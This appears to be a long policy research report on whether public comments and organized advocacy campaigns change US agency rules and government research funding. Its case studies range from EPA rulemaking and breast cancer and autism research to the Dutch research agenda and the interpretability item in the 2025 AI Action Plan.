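Citation counts therefore need careful interpretation. EPA cites group comments far more often than campaign letters, but this may be partly because the groups' objections worried its lawyers more.

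### Do comments change the research an agency uses?

*Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking* (Costa, Desmarais and Hird, 2019) comes closest to the question of research among the rulemaking studies. It examines the regulatory impact analysis for one major EPA rule on air pollution. In this document, an agency estimates a rule's costs and benefits, and the research it cites can change between the proposed and final rules. Costa and colleagues compared the text of the comments with that of the cited research to see whether EPA had updated its evidence in line with what commenters sent.

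Members of Congress and industry groups had the strongest effect on the changes. This matches an old theory in political science that agencies, the legislators who specialize in their field, and the regulated industry mainly exchange information with one another. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an AI safety group with a good list of studies might have more influence if a legislator sends it.

One rule is weak evidence for that advice. Many commenters push for the same change, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge, so it is hard to tell whose comment an official acted on. And when EPA newly cites a study that a comment mentioned, it may have learned of the study elsewhere.

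Kinnard (2026) provides some evidence against relying on a legislator's rank to influence an agency. He studied comments from members of Congress on rules the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed between 2010 and 2022. The commission was no more responsive to committee chairs and majority-party members than to other legislators, but it was more responsive to higher-quality comments. He measured responsiveness by citations, so his results may show which comments needed an answer rather than which changed a rule.

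The step from citing research to funding it is larger still. An agency can add a reference quickly without cutting anyone's budget. To fund a new line of research, it usually has to spend less on something else, and the people who lose money can object. Costa and colleagues show at most that comments can affect which existing studies officials rely on.

### Who supplies evidence on AI

Tran and colleagues studied public comments to the US government about AI. Their search of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, returned 208 results. They kept 40 dockets from ten agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response such as a report or guidance. The dockets were a mix of proposed rules and RFIs and held 13,698 comments.

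The team cut these to 2,664 that it considered substantive, mostly by removing 10,452 comments shorter than two pages. About 80 percent of those short comments came from individuals. The team also removed exact and near-duplicate comments within each docket, along with files such as spreadsheets and images. It then used language models to extract the sources each remaining comment cited and to help classify them.

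The table gives the number of sources cited relative to businesses, after adjusting for the length of the comment.

| Type of commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.13* | 3.33 |
| Civil society organization | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.20 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 5.57 | 2.84* |
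| University | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.19* |

An asterisk marks a figure that Tran and colleagues could not distinguish statistically from the business rate.

Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did in comments of the same length. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources, which suggests that companies describe their experience while their associations make the legal case. About 42 percent of the citations to research articles were to preprints, papers that had not yet gone through peer review, so an AI safety group doesn't need to wait for journal publication before sending its results to an agency.

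Over half of the commenters cited their own organization's work at least once. But 38 of them made about 55 percent of these self-citations, and those 38 included civil society groups and universities as well as businesses.

Because civil society groups cite many kinds of sources, Tran and colleagues call them "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen the choices open to a policymaker. This claim is stronger than the data support, because the study did not examine how commenters used their sources. An advocacy group can cite 40 papers that all support the policy it wants. Tran and colleagues do say that their measures indicate a comment's capacity to widen the debate, not the role its writer played.

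The study also does not measure influence. Tran and colleagues say they do not know what effect the citations had on regulators, and many of the dockets have not led to regulation. Since they kept only dockets that drew a response, they cannot compare these with dockets that agencies abandoned. The study would also have excluded a careful one-page letter proposing a single correction, because it would have been too short.

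The study's most important omission for campaigners is mass comments, which Tran and colleagues left out partly because the EPA research had found they had little effect. But that research concerned rules, and some of the 40 dockets are RFIs, where nobody has established whether volume matters. The study can show that universities and civil society groups already supply officials with plenty of research on AI, but not whether a few thousand letters would make officials read it more closely.

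### Comments before there is a proposal

By the time an agency publishes a proposed rule, its staff may have worked on the text for years and got approval from their superiors and OMB. Courts also expect a final rule to follow logically from the proposal, so an agency that wants to add something quite different may have to open another comment period. Dwidar mentions that some people think written comments matter little because agencies have already heard from interested groups while drafting, though she does not share this view.

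In *Understanding Commenter Influence During Agency Rule Development* (2009), Naughton, Schmid, Yackee and Zhan tested whether earlier comments do better by studying those the Department of Transportation received before it had proposed a rule. They concluded that such comments can influence what an agency proposes. Agencies often collect them through an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which they describe a problem and ask questions about it. The notice looks much like an RFI to a commenter.

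The resemblance is limited because a department that issues an advance notice is usually considering a regulation that it will have to defend in court. In addition, the study examined ordinary comments, mostly from organizations with a stake in transport, so it provides little evidence about mass comments.

Groups can also talk to officials privately before there is any proposal. Yackee studied these off-the-record, or "ex parte", contacts in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012). Her evidence, which came partly from interest groups' own reports, suggested that private contact can get an issue into a rule or keep one out. Lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their importance, but this kind of influence leaves few documents for researchers to check.

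Private contact also favors groups that have the resources to keep it up. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) traced a complete set of EPA rules on toxic air pollution through their full history. They argue that interest groups' involvement is unbalanced at stages the public rarely sees, including the period before a proposal, and that this imbalance affects the rules. An AI safety group that learns of a rule from the Federal Register may find that the affected companies have already discussed it with the agency.

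The early stage of the Volcker Rule is the best test of whether a mass campaign can correct this. The rule limits banks' trading for their own profit. Congress ordered it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. A council of financial regulators had to study how to implement the rule, and invited comments before doing so. In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec examined the roughly 8,000 letters the council received and logs of the meetings agencies held before they proposed a rule.

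Most of the letters were nearly identical copies from members of the public, who wanted a strong rule but offered little help in writing one. For example, calls to be tough on the banks did not address the hard question of how to tell banned trading from the trading that banks do for customers. Financial firms and their trade groups sent long, detailed letters, and they and their lawyers took part in the great majority of the meetings.

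Krawiec did not measure how much the letters changed the rule. They may have reminded officials that the public was still angry and made it harder to give banks everything they asked for. But the case shows that an early comment period does not by itself produce better-informed comments or equal access. Supporters who copied a letter before the proposal provided the same kind of information as those who copy one afterward.

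### Are requests for information a better opportunity?

An agency usually issues an RFI before it writes a draft, so commenters don't have to overcome its attachment to its own proposal or get it to admit a mistake. Officials who need to fill a chapter on AI research priorities may welcome a clear paragraph on interpretability.

They can also leave the paragraph out without giving a reason. Love's results suggest that commenters lose fewer changes than they might fear when an agency has no legal duty to respond, because much of what the duty produces is explanation rather than changes. But some arguments change rules only because an agency's lawyers insist on addressing them, and people who comment on RFIs lose those changes.

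An agency may cite a comment in a research plan because it found the comment useful or because it wants to show that it consulted widely. It is unlikely to be protecting itself from a lawsuit. A researcher could tell the first two reasons apart only by comparing the plan with earlier drafts or with what officials had already said they wanted.

RFIs look more promising than rules for a group with a specific, well-supported research proposal, particularly if different kinds of organizations sign it. For mass comments, RFIs look less binding than rules but not clearly more promising. The closest precedent, the Volcker letters, gives no sign that officials find copied letters more useful at an early stage. Both judgments are indirect, because none of these studies follows the same request through both an RFI and a proposed rule.

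An RFI may not come early in a funder's planning either. By the time an agency publishes one, it has chosen the questions, and its program managers may have held workshops and discussed their plans with scientists they know. *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology and health* (2026) recommends that scientists serve on advisory boards and meet regulators in person as well as send comments. If Yackee's findings about rules apply to research, such conversations may determine whether an RFI includes any questions about AI safety.

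## Have organized campaigns redirected government research before?

Organized campaigns have won government research money before, mostly in medicine. The campaigners who succeeded went to legislators rather than waiting for an agency to ask for comments. Governments have also asked the public what scientists should study, as the United States did for autism and the Netherlands did for research as a whole. In those cases, the link between what people requested and what the government funded is much weaker.

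### Breast cancer research in the defense budget

In October 1991 the National Breast Cancer Coalition, a new alliance of patient groups, aimed to send Washington 175,000 letters asking for more research money, one for each woman diagnosed with the disease that year, and generated more than 600,000. The trade newsletter The Cancer Letter reported in summer 1992, in *Breast Cancer Coalition to Congress*, that about 140,000 had gone to the White House, which had still not acknowledged them. The rest presumably went to Congress, since the Cancer History Project describes the letters as delivered to Congress and the president. Some of the letters counted may have been petition signatures, because Kay Dickersin, an epidemiologist who took part, told the project that she and others had collected names on petitions at light rail stops.

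To work out what the money should fund, the coalition also held hearings where breast cancer researchers recommended studies and said what they would cost, according to SNAC's archival biography *Dickersin, Kay*. In February 1992 a task force of activists, physicians and scientists settled on $300 million more for the coming year, which would have raised federal spending on breast cancer research to $433 million. The National Cancer Institute (NCI) had said that about $220 million would cover every good research opportunity.

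Health officials did not want the extra money on these terms. Bernadine Healy, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which includes NCI, told a congressman that setting aside so much for women's research would be "destructive to planning." The American Cancer Society belonged to the coalition but opposed taking funds from other NCI programs. In the summer of 1992 the House Appropriations Committee proposed making NCI spend $40 million more on breast cancer out of its existing budget. The coalition's lobbyist was disappointed that diseases would have to compete for funds, and said the group would look for money in the defense research budget.

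In The Cancer Letter's *How 1960s activism shaped the movement*, Fran Visco, the coalition's president, says Senator Tom Harkin then got $220 million into the domestic budget but could not find the rest there. He first tried to transfer money between the domestic and defense budgets, but that required a supermajority and failed. A second amendment, which left $210 million in the defense budget for a breast cancer program, needed only a simple majority and passed. The two sums come to $430 million, almost exactly what the coalition had demanded.

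The Army ran the program, which was for fiscal year 1993. The National Breast Cancer Coalition credits the program to its own campaign, along with Harkin and Senator Alfonse D'Amato, in *Legislative Priority #1*. CDMRP, the Defense Department office that manages the program, also credits the coalition, though in a tribute to one of its advocates. Neither source is neutral, and the campaign was lucky in its timing. It was an election year, and Bill Clinton, then running for president, had endorsed the $300 million. The Cold War had also just ended, which made the defense budget a natural place to look for money.

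Even so, the evidence that the campaign had influence is stronger than for most campaigns. Before Congress voted, the directors of NIH and NCI had gone on record with lower figures or objections, so the coalition was not asking for something officials already planned to do. The letters alone probably weren't enough, since nine months after they went out the coalition had only the promise of diverted funds. Getting a program also took a costed request, a friendly senator and a change of budget.

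Much of the research was probably additional too, because the Army had little breast cancer work that it could relabel. The Institute of Medicine's *A Review of the Department of Defense's Program for Breast Cancer Research* (1997) puts the department's other spending on the disease at about $3.8 million for fiscal 1994. Scientists were ready to use the money and had sent the Army more than 3,000 letters of intent by September 1993, according to an index of old headlines from The Cancer Letter (2025). Some would have found other funding, and the NCI's director, Samuel Broder, called the defense money a threat to the national cancer program. But Congress had provided well over $400 million by October 1996, according to a letter the Institute of Medicine sent to researchers. Congress has funded the program every year since, and the coalition asked for $150 million for fiscal 2026.

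The letters went to members of Congress, who could respond by voting for the money. This matters for anyone planning a comment campaign, because an official who reads replies to an RFI usually has no money to give, even if a thousand people write in.

### Disease advocacy across many diseases

A single successful campaign could be a fluke, and few people write about patient groups whose letters achieved nothing. *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (Best, 2012) avoided this problem by tracking federal funding for 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007, whether or not anyone had campaigned for them. Diseases with strong advocacy organizations received millions of dollars more, according to *Patient-led advocacy has changed how US government funds medical research* (Medical Xpress, 2012). Over roughly the same period, the number of large disease nonprofits grew from about 400 to more than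 1,000.

Best also found that advocacy changed how legislators thought about research money in general. According to The Society Pages' summary of her argument, legislators came to see patients, rather than researchers, as the people who benefit from it. That made it natural to compare diseases and ask whether each group of patients was getting its share. One breast cancer campaigner made such a comparison by calculating what the disease would receive if the government funded it in proportion to AIDS.

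In a press release that Healio (2012) quoted, Best said that patients with lung cancer and liver disease lose out under this way of thinking because of stigma, and that people with pancreatic cancer often die before they have time to tell their stories. She also noted that the NIH budget was growing rapidly in the years she studied. Legislators could therefore give one disease more money without cutting another's funding, which is harder when the total budget is flat.

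Her data can't fully separate advocacy from other reasons for funding a disease. A promising discovery might bring in donors, activists and government money at the same time. She also measured the strength of organizations, which do many things besides sending letters.

### Requests that an agency is free to ignore

In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, Hegde and Sampat (2015) looked more closely at how lobbying affects an agency's grants. They studied 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008 and about 50 organizations that had lobbied on research into at least one of them.

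Hegde's research on lobbying and NIH funding examined the "soft earmark," a sentence in an appropriations committee's report that urges NIH to support research on a particular disease. Soft earmarks have no legal force. Hegde told the Wall Street Journal that NIH tends to act on them anyway because the same committees will decide its budget the following year (interview excerpted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Deepak Hegde's research on the impact of lobbying on NIH funding*, 2014).

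Suppose a group for people with a rare muscle disease persuades a committee member to add such a sentence. NIH can then issue a call for proposals on the disease, though it is unlikely to fund a named laboratory. For most NIH grants, however, scientists propose their own topics, and reviewers rank the proposals on merit. If soft earmarks matter, they should therefore affect the grants NIH solicits more than the grants scientists propose unprompted.

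Hegde and Sampat found this. Their regressions compare each disease with itself over time and adjust for deaths, hospital use and scientific publications. The table gives the association between a disease's earmarks in one year and its new NIH funding in the next.

| Type of NIH grant | Estimate | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All new grants | 0.054 | 0.031 |
| Grants NIH solicited | 0.165 | 0.060 |
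| Grants on topics scientists chose themselves | 0.047 | 0.043 |

Both earmarks and funding are on logarithmic scales, so the estimates do not translate into dollars per earmark and matter only relative to each other. The estimate for solicited grants is almost three times its standard error, while the estimate for grants on topics scientists chose themselves could easily be zero. Solicited grants made up less than a third of the total, so the estimate for all grants is small and uncertain.

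When groups spent more on lobbying for a disease, that disease had more earmarks the next year (0.246, standard error 0.115). Once the model included earmarks, lobbying had no remaining association with solicited grants (0.001, standard error 0.062). So lobbying seems to have led to earmark language in committee reports, which then led to calls for proposals. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* gives the overall effect as 3 to 15 percent of NIH's new spending on rare diseases.

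Critics of this lobbying worry that it directs money to the loudest groups. Hegde and Sampat think it may also provide useful information, because funding changes followed lobbying more often where the science had recently advanced. But a breakthrough could produce the same pattern by prompting the lobbying, the earmark and the NIH's interest all at once, and a count of publications would only partly capture such a breakthrough.

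Winning support from members of Congress looks more promising for campaigns about research than for campaigns about rules, because members can help fund research they want. In rulemaking, where legislators can complain about a rule they dislike, Judge-Lord found no sign that their support made coalitions more successful.

### The US autism research plan

The Combating Autism Act of 2006 set up the Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee and required it to write a research plan with budget figures and update the plan every year. In early 2009 the committee had 12 members from federal agencies and six from the public. The plan is only advisory, and Thomas Insel, who chaired the committee, told members that its figures "are not commitments of dollars."

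The transcript *Full Committee Meeting* (Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee, 2009) shows how the committee handled replies to its request for information on a draft plan. Staff had inserted the public's suggestions into the draft in blue, with footnotes giving their sources. Insel explained that they had done this "to reflect that we have heard them," and that members could decide whether to keep any. Members then voted on the suggestions one at a time. One commenter had asked for the plan to mention people who use communication devices. Two members supported the change, and one member replied that the document was already getting too long. Members also voted down a sentence about using the first-hand experience of autistic people and their families, then adopted a shorter version.

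This procedural response was more careful than most commenters receive, but it led to few substantive changes that day. The committee spent about as much of the morning on vaccines as on the public's suggestions.

Some parents' groups believed that vaccines cause autism and wanted the government to study the question further, although large studies had already found no link. At its previous meeting, the committee had narrowly voted to add two such studies to the plan. The first, at $10 million, would have determined whether researchers could compare the health of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The second, at $6 million, would have looked for biological mechanisms. In January 2009 the committee removed both from its list of objectives, by votes of 13 to 4 and 10 to 5.

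Members reasoned that the scientists advising the committee had not proposed either study, and that another federal committee already advised on vaccine safety and had experts in the subject, which the autism committee lacked. Insel also worried about how a vote would look while the health department was in litigation over vaccines. Lyn Redwood of SafeMinds, a group that wanted the research, protested that public members had favored the studies and federal members had opposed them. Insel disputed her account.

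Several members said they were voting to coordinate with the vaccine committee, not to oppose the research, so the outcome was not simply a defeat of the campaign by science. Advisory committees rarely have to reject a demand outright, because they can refer it to someone else.

The advocates were also divided. According to *Plan for Federal Autism Research Marked by Debate on Vaccines* (Samuels, 2009), Alison Singer, a public member and an executive at Autism Speaks, the largest autism charity, resigned from the charity the day before so that she could vote to remove the studies. Autism Speaks then withdrew its support for the plan. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, a group run by autistic people, complained that the remaining 40 objectives, at about $789 million, still focused too much on causes and prevention and too little on services that improve people's lives.

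The Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee then received letters, including one demanding that it reinstate the vaccine studies. Another commenter asked whether members discussed public comments at all, and why they had left hers out. When the committee issued a new request for information that summer, it received 290 replies. Staff condensed them into a list of ideas for the Office of Autism Research Coordination's *2009 IACC Request for Information* (2009). The list includes both "Restore vaccine initiatives to the Strategic Plan" and, four lines further down, "Stop pursuing vaccine research." An idea from a single person could get its own line, so when a group sent the same request many times, the only effect on the list was a longer endnote.

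Autism Speaks lobbied for vaccine research again that autumn. Disability Scoop's *Will Feds Fund Autism Vaccine Research?* reported that the committee's next vote was so ambiguous that the two sides disagreed about its outcome. When the 2010 plan came out, Disability Scoop's *Federal Autism Research Plan Unveiled, Vaccines Still An Issue* said it left vaccine research possible. Singer (2010), in *Government Autism Committee*, announced the same plan under a headline saying there would be no vaccine research that year. A campaign that counts favorable wording as a win may find its opponents quoting the same page.

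The government eventually paid for new vaccine studies because Robert F. Kennedy Jr. commissioned them after becoming health secretary in 2025, not because of a comment. He had promoted the supposed link to autism for years. By August 2026, the research had missed its deadline and produced no evidence of a link, according to *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026). Kennedy also replaced every member of the autism committee, and some of the new members had promoted the same idea, according to *Exclusive-Kennedy names new chair for US autism advisory panel, sources say* (Aboulenein, 2026). Yet the new committee's draft plan did not mention vaccines, so the studies were funded without the plan's support. The plan proposed raising federal autism spending from $390.4 million to $747.4 million a year, mostly for medical care and lifelong support, according to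 KSL's *Kennedy advisers propose doubling US autism spending on care, family support*. It is unclear whether Congress will fund the increase.

The 2026 plan also shows that a large response can overwhelm a small staff. In *While the IACC Strategic Plan Passed, Our Community Remains Deeply Concerned* (Allred, 2026), a group of disability organizations complained that 4,100 pages of comments, nearly half the total, had reached committee members only the day before they met. Staff said they could only look for recurring themes, and several members relied on AI summaries, but the committee still approved the plan.

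### The Dutch National Research Agenda

In 2015 the Dutch government wanted a national research agenda, so a coalition of universities, research funders and business associations invited anyone in the country to submit questions for science to answer. People submitted about 11,700 questions. Many came from scientists, so this was not purely a survey of laypeople.

Juries of researchers sorted the questions and merged those that overlapped. The published agenda had 140 broad questions, one for every 84 submissions, and its organizers grouped these into 25 "routes," such as the origins of life, quantum technology and the responsible use of big data. Someone who had asked a specific question, such as one about errors in medical software, could probably find a route that covered it, but the routes were so broad that almost any researcher looking for a grant could find one too.

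Research funding increased slowly, and partly for reasons other than the questions. The universities and their allies used the agenda to lobby for about €1 billion more a year for research. The government that took office in 2017 promised about €400 million a year, and some of it went to a Dutch Research Council program based on the routes. The program funds consortia in which researchers work with companies, public bodies and community groups, and its budget later reached roughly €130 million a year.

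The public consultation probably helped secure funding, since ministers find it easier to fund an agenda that thousands of people contributed to than one that universities wrote for themselves. Showing that the consultation changed which research got done is much harder. The routes were broad enough to include most of what Dutch scientists already studied, and the government could have increased research spending without consulting anyone. An organized group that submitted the same question 500 times would have gained little, because the juries merged duplicates and did not count votes.

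### When campaigns for research money succeed

These cases suggest four conditions that make it easier to redirect research. The conditions are closer to informed guesses than to tested findings, because they come from a handful of well-documented examples.

| Campaign | Did its target control money? | Were researchers ready? | Were there identifiable beneficiaries? | Was opposition weak? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
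| Breast cancer, 1991–93 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Vaccine studies in the autism plan, 2009 | No | Some | Yes, but divided | No |
| Dutch agenda, 2015 | Not at first | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI safety, through an RFI | No | Yes | Few | Partly |

AI safety has a research community. Universities, nonprofits and AI companies employ people who work on interpretability, robustness and evaluation, and a well-funded call for proposals would attract many of them. This matters because NIH responded to Congress by soliciting proposals, which does little good without qualified applicants.

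AI safety research has no equivalent of patients. Most of the people the research would protect don't know it, and the harms that worry researchers most have not happened yet. Some families who blame a chatbot for a relative's death have spoken to Congress, and legislators listened. But those families mainly want safer products for children now, and that goal overlaps only partly with research on controlling more advanced systems. If Best is right that legislators think about research in terms of who benefits, an AI safety group may need to find people who depend on AI systems in hospitals or banks and can explain how a failure would harm them.

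It is harder to judge how much opposition an AI safety campaign would face. Almost nobody objects to making AI systems reliable, and the scientific evidence doesn't undercut the case for research on it, as it did for research on a link between vaccines and autism. Researchers do disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. A campaign that asks for interpretability research can avoid that dispute, but one that asks for a research plan declaring AI an existential threat would provoke it. Other computer scientists are more likely to object, if the money comes out of their grants. The American Cancer Society objected to the same kind of transfer in 1992, and the breast cancer coalition responded by finding money that wasn't going to research on other diseases.

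The condition a campaign can most easily change is whether its target controls money, because organizers choose where to send their letters. A group that has already drafted a reply to an RFI could send the same request to the members of Congress who write research agencies' budgets and ask for one sentence in a committee report.

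## What did 10,068 comments do to the 2025 US AI Action Plan?

In January 2025 President Trump gave his staff 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. The Office of Science and Technology Policy led the work, and on February 6 it issued a request for information on what the plan should include. In the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), officials asked universities, companies, industry groups and state, local and tribal governments to suggest actions that would strengthen America's position in AI and spare business unnecessary burdens. Comments closed on March 15, and the plan came out on July 23.

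This case comes close to what an AI safety group would attempt. OSTP asked for comments before it had a draft of the plan, and under the finished plan, DARPA was to start a program on interpretability. But most commenters wrote about copyright, which the plan does not mention.

### Who answered

NITRD's official docket page, *Comments Received in Response to*, holds 10,068 responses. Staff removed duplicates before publishing the responses and did not say how many, so a form-letter campaign could have sent thousands of copies that are not on the page.

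The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank with AI proposals of its own, used AI to sort the comments. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counts 9,313 submissions from individuals, about 40 percent of them anonymous or under an obvious pseudonym. Around 95 percent of these 9,313, or roughly 8,800, concerned AI and copyright. IFP judged more than 90 percent of the individual submissions to be extremely short, negative and without substance. The 4,784 policy recommendations it extracted came from 721 submissions by organizations.

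*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard working paper, used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to label each comment by type of sender and by up to two of six "worldviews", such as accelerationist or safety advocate. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the type of sender about 99 percent of the time and on worldview about 85 percent of the time. The researchers then corrected a few labels by hand and read 45 comments closely.

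Gemini discarded only 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, so Carvão and colleagues at Harvard kept 95 percent of the docket. IFP set aside 93 percent before looking for recommendations. The Harvard team wanted any real opinion on AI policy, while IFP wanted proposals the government could carry out. A two-line letter calling AI training theft, for example, gives an opinion but no such proposal, so only the Harvard team would keep it. Someone drafting a list of tasks for federal agencies probably read the comments more as IFP did.

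The docket can't be a representative snapshot of American opinion, although Carvão and colleagues call it one. The commenters chose themselves, and a single subject attracted most of them. The letters showed that many people who care about creative work were angry, but not how many Americans agreed with them.

### How organized were the copyright comments?

Organizations in the creative industries clearly coordinated. More than 400 film and music figures, including Ben Stiller, Cate Blanchett and Paul McCartney, signed a letter asking OSTP not to roll back copyright protections to benefit AI companies (Spangler, *Ben Stiller, Mark Ruffalo and More Than 400 Hollywood Names Urge Trump*, 2025). According to Abdullahi's *Paul McCartney Gives 400 Creatives' Voices Wings*, the organizers kept collecting names after the deadline. A Change.org petition, *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI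 and Google*, carried a joint statement from the entertainment industry. Music publishers, songwriters and performers' unions also filed a joint comment (Music Business Worldwide, *What the RIAA, NMPA and other music organizations want*).

Some coordination was less visible. The Copyright Alliance (2025) and the Digital Media Licensing Association (2025) opened their comments with almost the same long sentence. They may have drafted it together, or one may have copied the other's boilerplate. AI Progress (2025), a nonprofit coalition, also wrote about copyright, and the docket file containing its comment is named for Avoq, a public affairs firm.

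IFP and the Harvard team sorted comments by sender and subject but did not trace who had prompted the roughly 8,800 letters from individuals. Szymczak (2025), one of those individuals, argued that the value of creative work should go to its creators and that AI companies should disclose their training data. He also said he finds AI systems useful. He could have written from a group's talking points or after reading about the issue in the news.

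Organization is harder to detect when duplicates are removed, and also when a competent campaign advises people to write about their own experience. Later in 2025, when the White House issued another RFI on AI, The Trichordist's *Artist Rights Are Innovation, Too!* urged musicians to comment and gave them that advice. Such an appeal produces letters with little shared text, so neither OSTP's staff nor a researcher with matching software would flag them as copies.

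The organizations ran a campaign, but it is unclear whether the individual commenters were part of it. If Judge-Lord is right that organizations mobilize nearly all comments, a large share of these came in response to an organization's appeal. The many pseudonyms are weak evidence against this, because groups that run form-letter drives usually want their supporters' names and addresses.

The campaign also had organized opponents. OpenAI pressed the administration for looser treatment of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission, while the Association of American Publishers asked it to reject a "bloated fair use defense," as Publishers Weekly reported. The Library Copyright Alliance sided with the AI companies in *LCA Comments on Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), agreeing that fair use covers the copying that AI systems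 need.

### What the plan left out

IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy, provides the best check on what the plan omitted. Its analysts compared the plan with 755 comments from organizations, which equals the docket's total minus the individuals IFP counted. They don't explain how they coded the comments or how common a request had to be to count as a trend, so their results are informed judgments rather than measurements.

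IAPP found three common requests missing from the plan: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. President Trump did discuss copyright in his speech launching the plan, but warned against enforcing it so strictly that it would hold back innovation.

The copyright campaign's result depends on what each commenter wanted. The Hollywood letter asked the government not to weaken existing protections, and the plan didn't weaken them. Under Judge-Lord's scoring, which counts requests to leave a provision alone, that would be at least a partial success. The plan also didn't endorse OpenAI's view of fair use. But people who wanted something new, such as Szymczak's disclosure rule, got nothing, and the president's speech leaned toward the AI companies. I would call the plan's text a stalemate, but the overall outcome was probably a loss for the campaign.

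The plan also contains priorities that few commenters had requested. According to IAPP, only a handful of organizations emphasized "woke AI," yet the administration made it a top priority and issued an executive order on it the day it released the plan.

### What the plan said about safety research

The safety research appears under the heading "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs." The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, says that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and argues that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and other settings "where lives are at stake."

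They recommend three actions:

- DARPA should lead a technology program on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness," working with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office formerly called the AI Safety Institute.
- The next national AI research plan should make the same three subjects a priority.
- Agencies and universities should hold a hackathon to test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws.

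Control here means keeping an AI system's behavior within limits people set, and adversarial robustness means a system keeps working when someone tries to fool it. Under another heading, on evaluations, the plan calls for NIST, NSF and the Department of Energy to support the science of measuring AI models, and for testbeds where researchers can try out new systems safely.

This was a substantial gain in wording for AI safety researchers, but the item carried no budget. Dean Ball, the plan's main staff writer, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan* that agencies could carry out the plan's actions with existing money and legal powers. At least one agency took up the item, as DARPA (2026) later cited it as a basis for its AI Forge program.

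Commenters who asked for safety research got more of what they wanted than those who asked for safety rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, wanted the government to empower the AI Safety Institute and to require leading AI companies with federal contracts to have safeguards against weapons of mass destruction. It also suggested that the institute evaluate foreign models such as DeepSeek's to see how far ahead America was. The plan gives the renamed institute many tasks, including evaluations of Chinese models, but one of those evaluations checks for Communist Party talking points and censorship. If the group's comment influenced this part of the plan, officials adapted the request to their own aim.

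IAPP treats the research funding for understanding AI systems as one of a few "slight nods" to commenters who wanted guardrails. That is a reasonable reading, but this administration may have been able to accept the research program because it requires nothing of companies.

### Who had asked for the DARPA program?

*AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match by subject. The four researchers, from Northeastern University, MIT, the startup Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce, argued that the country that understands AI's inner workings will dominate the industry, much as biochemistry let companies master medicine. They warned that researchers were studying China's DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave them no access to the internal calculations of its reasoning models.

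| | Comment by Bau and colleagues | Action Plan item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subjects | Interpretability, plus standards for interpretability and control | Interpretability, control and adversarial robustness |
| Agencies | NSF, DARPA, the Department of Energy and others to fund it | DARPA to lead, with CAISI and NSF |
| Standards | A working group at NIST | None in this item |
| Computing power | Dedicated resources for interpretability researchers | None in this item |
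| Main reason | American leadership in industry and science | Dependable AI for defense and other high-stakes uses |

The item overlaps with Bau and colleagues' comment, but only in fairly general terms. Their most distinctive request was support for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a system that lets outsiders study a model's calculations without copying the model. The item doesn't mention it. If it did, that would be strong evidence that someone at OSTP had used their comment. The combination of interpretability and control is weaker evidence, because AI safety researchers were already using both terms and a drafter could have found them elsewhere.

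Other commenters asked for DARPA money more directly. IFP groups similar recommendations into clusters. In one cluster, in the basic science category, organizations asked DARPA and its intelligence counterpart, IARPA, to fund work on the "robustness, reliability, explainability, and security" of AI models and hardware. In another, organizations asked for programs on interpretability. IFP doesn't say which organizations, or how many, were behind either cluster, so we can only guess that there were few, based on how many other subjects the organizations raised. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, also mentioned robustness and interpretability in a comment, but as examples of what federal research money supports.

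The Harvard classification can't fill this gap. Under its prompt, Gemini labels a comment a "National Security Hawk" if it stresses American leadership in international competition. Bau and colleagues wrote almost entirely about that, so Gemini may well have given their request for safety research this label. Adapting arguments to the administration is sensible lobbying, but it makes researchers harder to count as safety advocates.

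Arguments for interpretability also reached Washington outside the docket. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommended federal investment in the field and argued that unreliable AI would limit high-stakes uses, which is very close to the plan's reasoning. The memo draws on an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in April 2025, so the memo probably appeared after the comment period ended. An official who read the memo would have seen the same argument without reading the comments.

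None of these organizations would have expected a citation if OSTP had used their words. Bau and colleagues' comment includes a notice that the government may reuse its contents without attribution. Because this was a request for information, OSTP didn't have to answer the comments, and the plan contains no account of which suggestions OSTP accepted or why.

### How the main drafter used the comments

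Ball joined OSTP in mid-April, according to MeriTalk, about a month after comments had closed. He told Lawfare that leading the drafting was a large part of the job from the start. In Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said that by late April the draft was about 75 percent similar to the published plan. The interviewer was an IFP colleague of the people who analyzed the docket.

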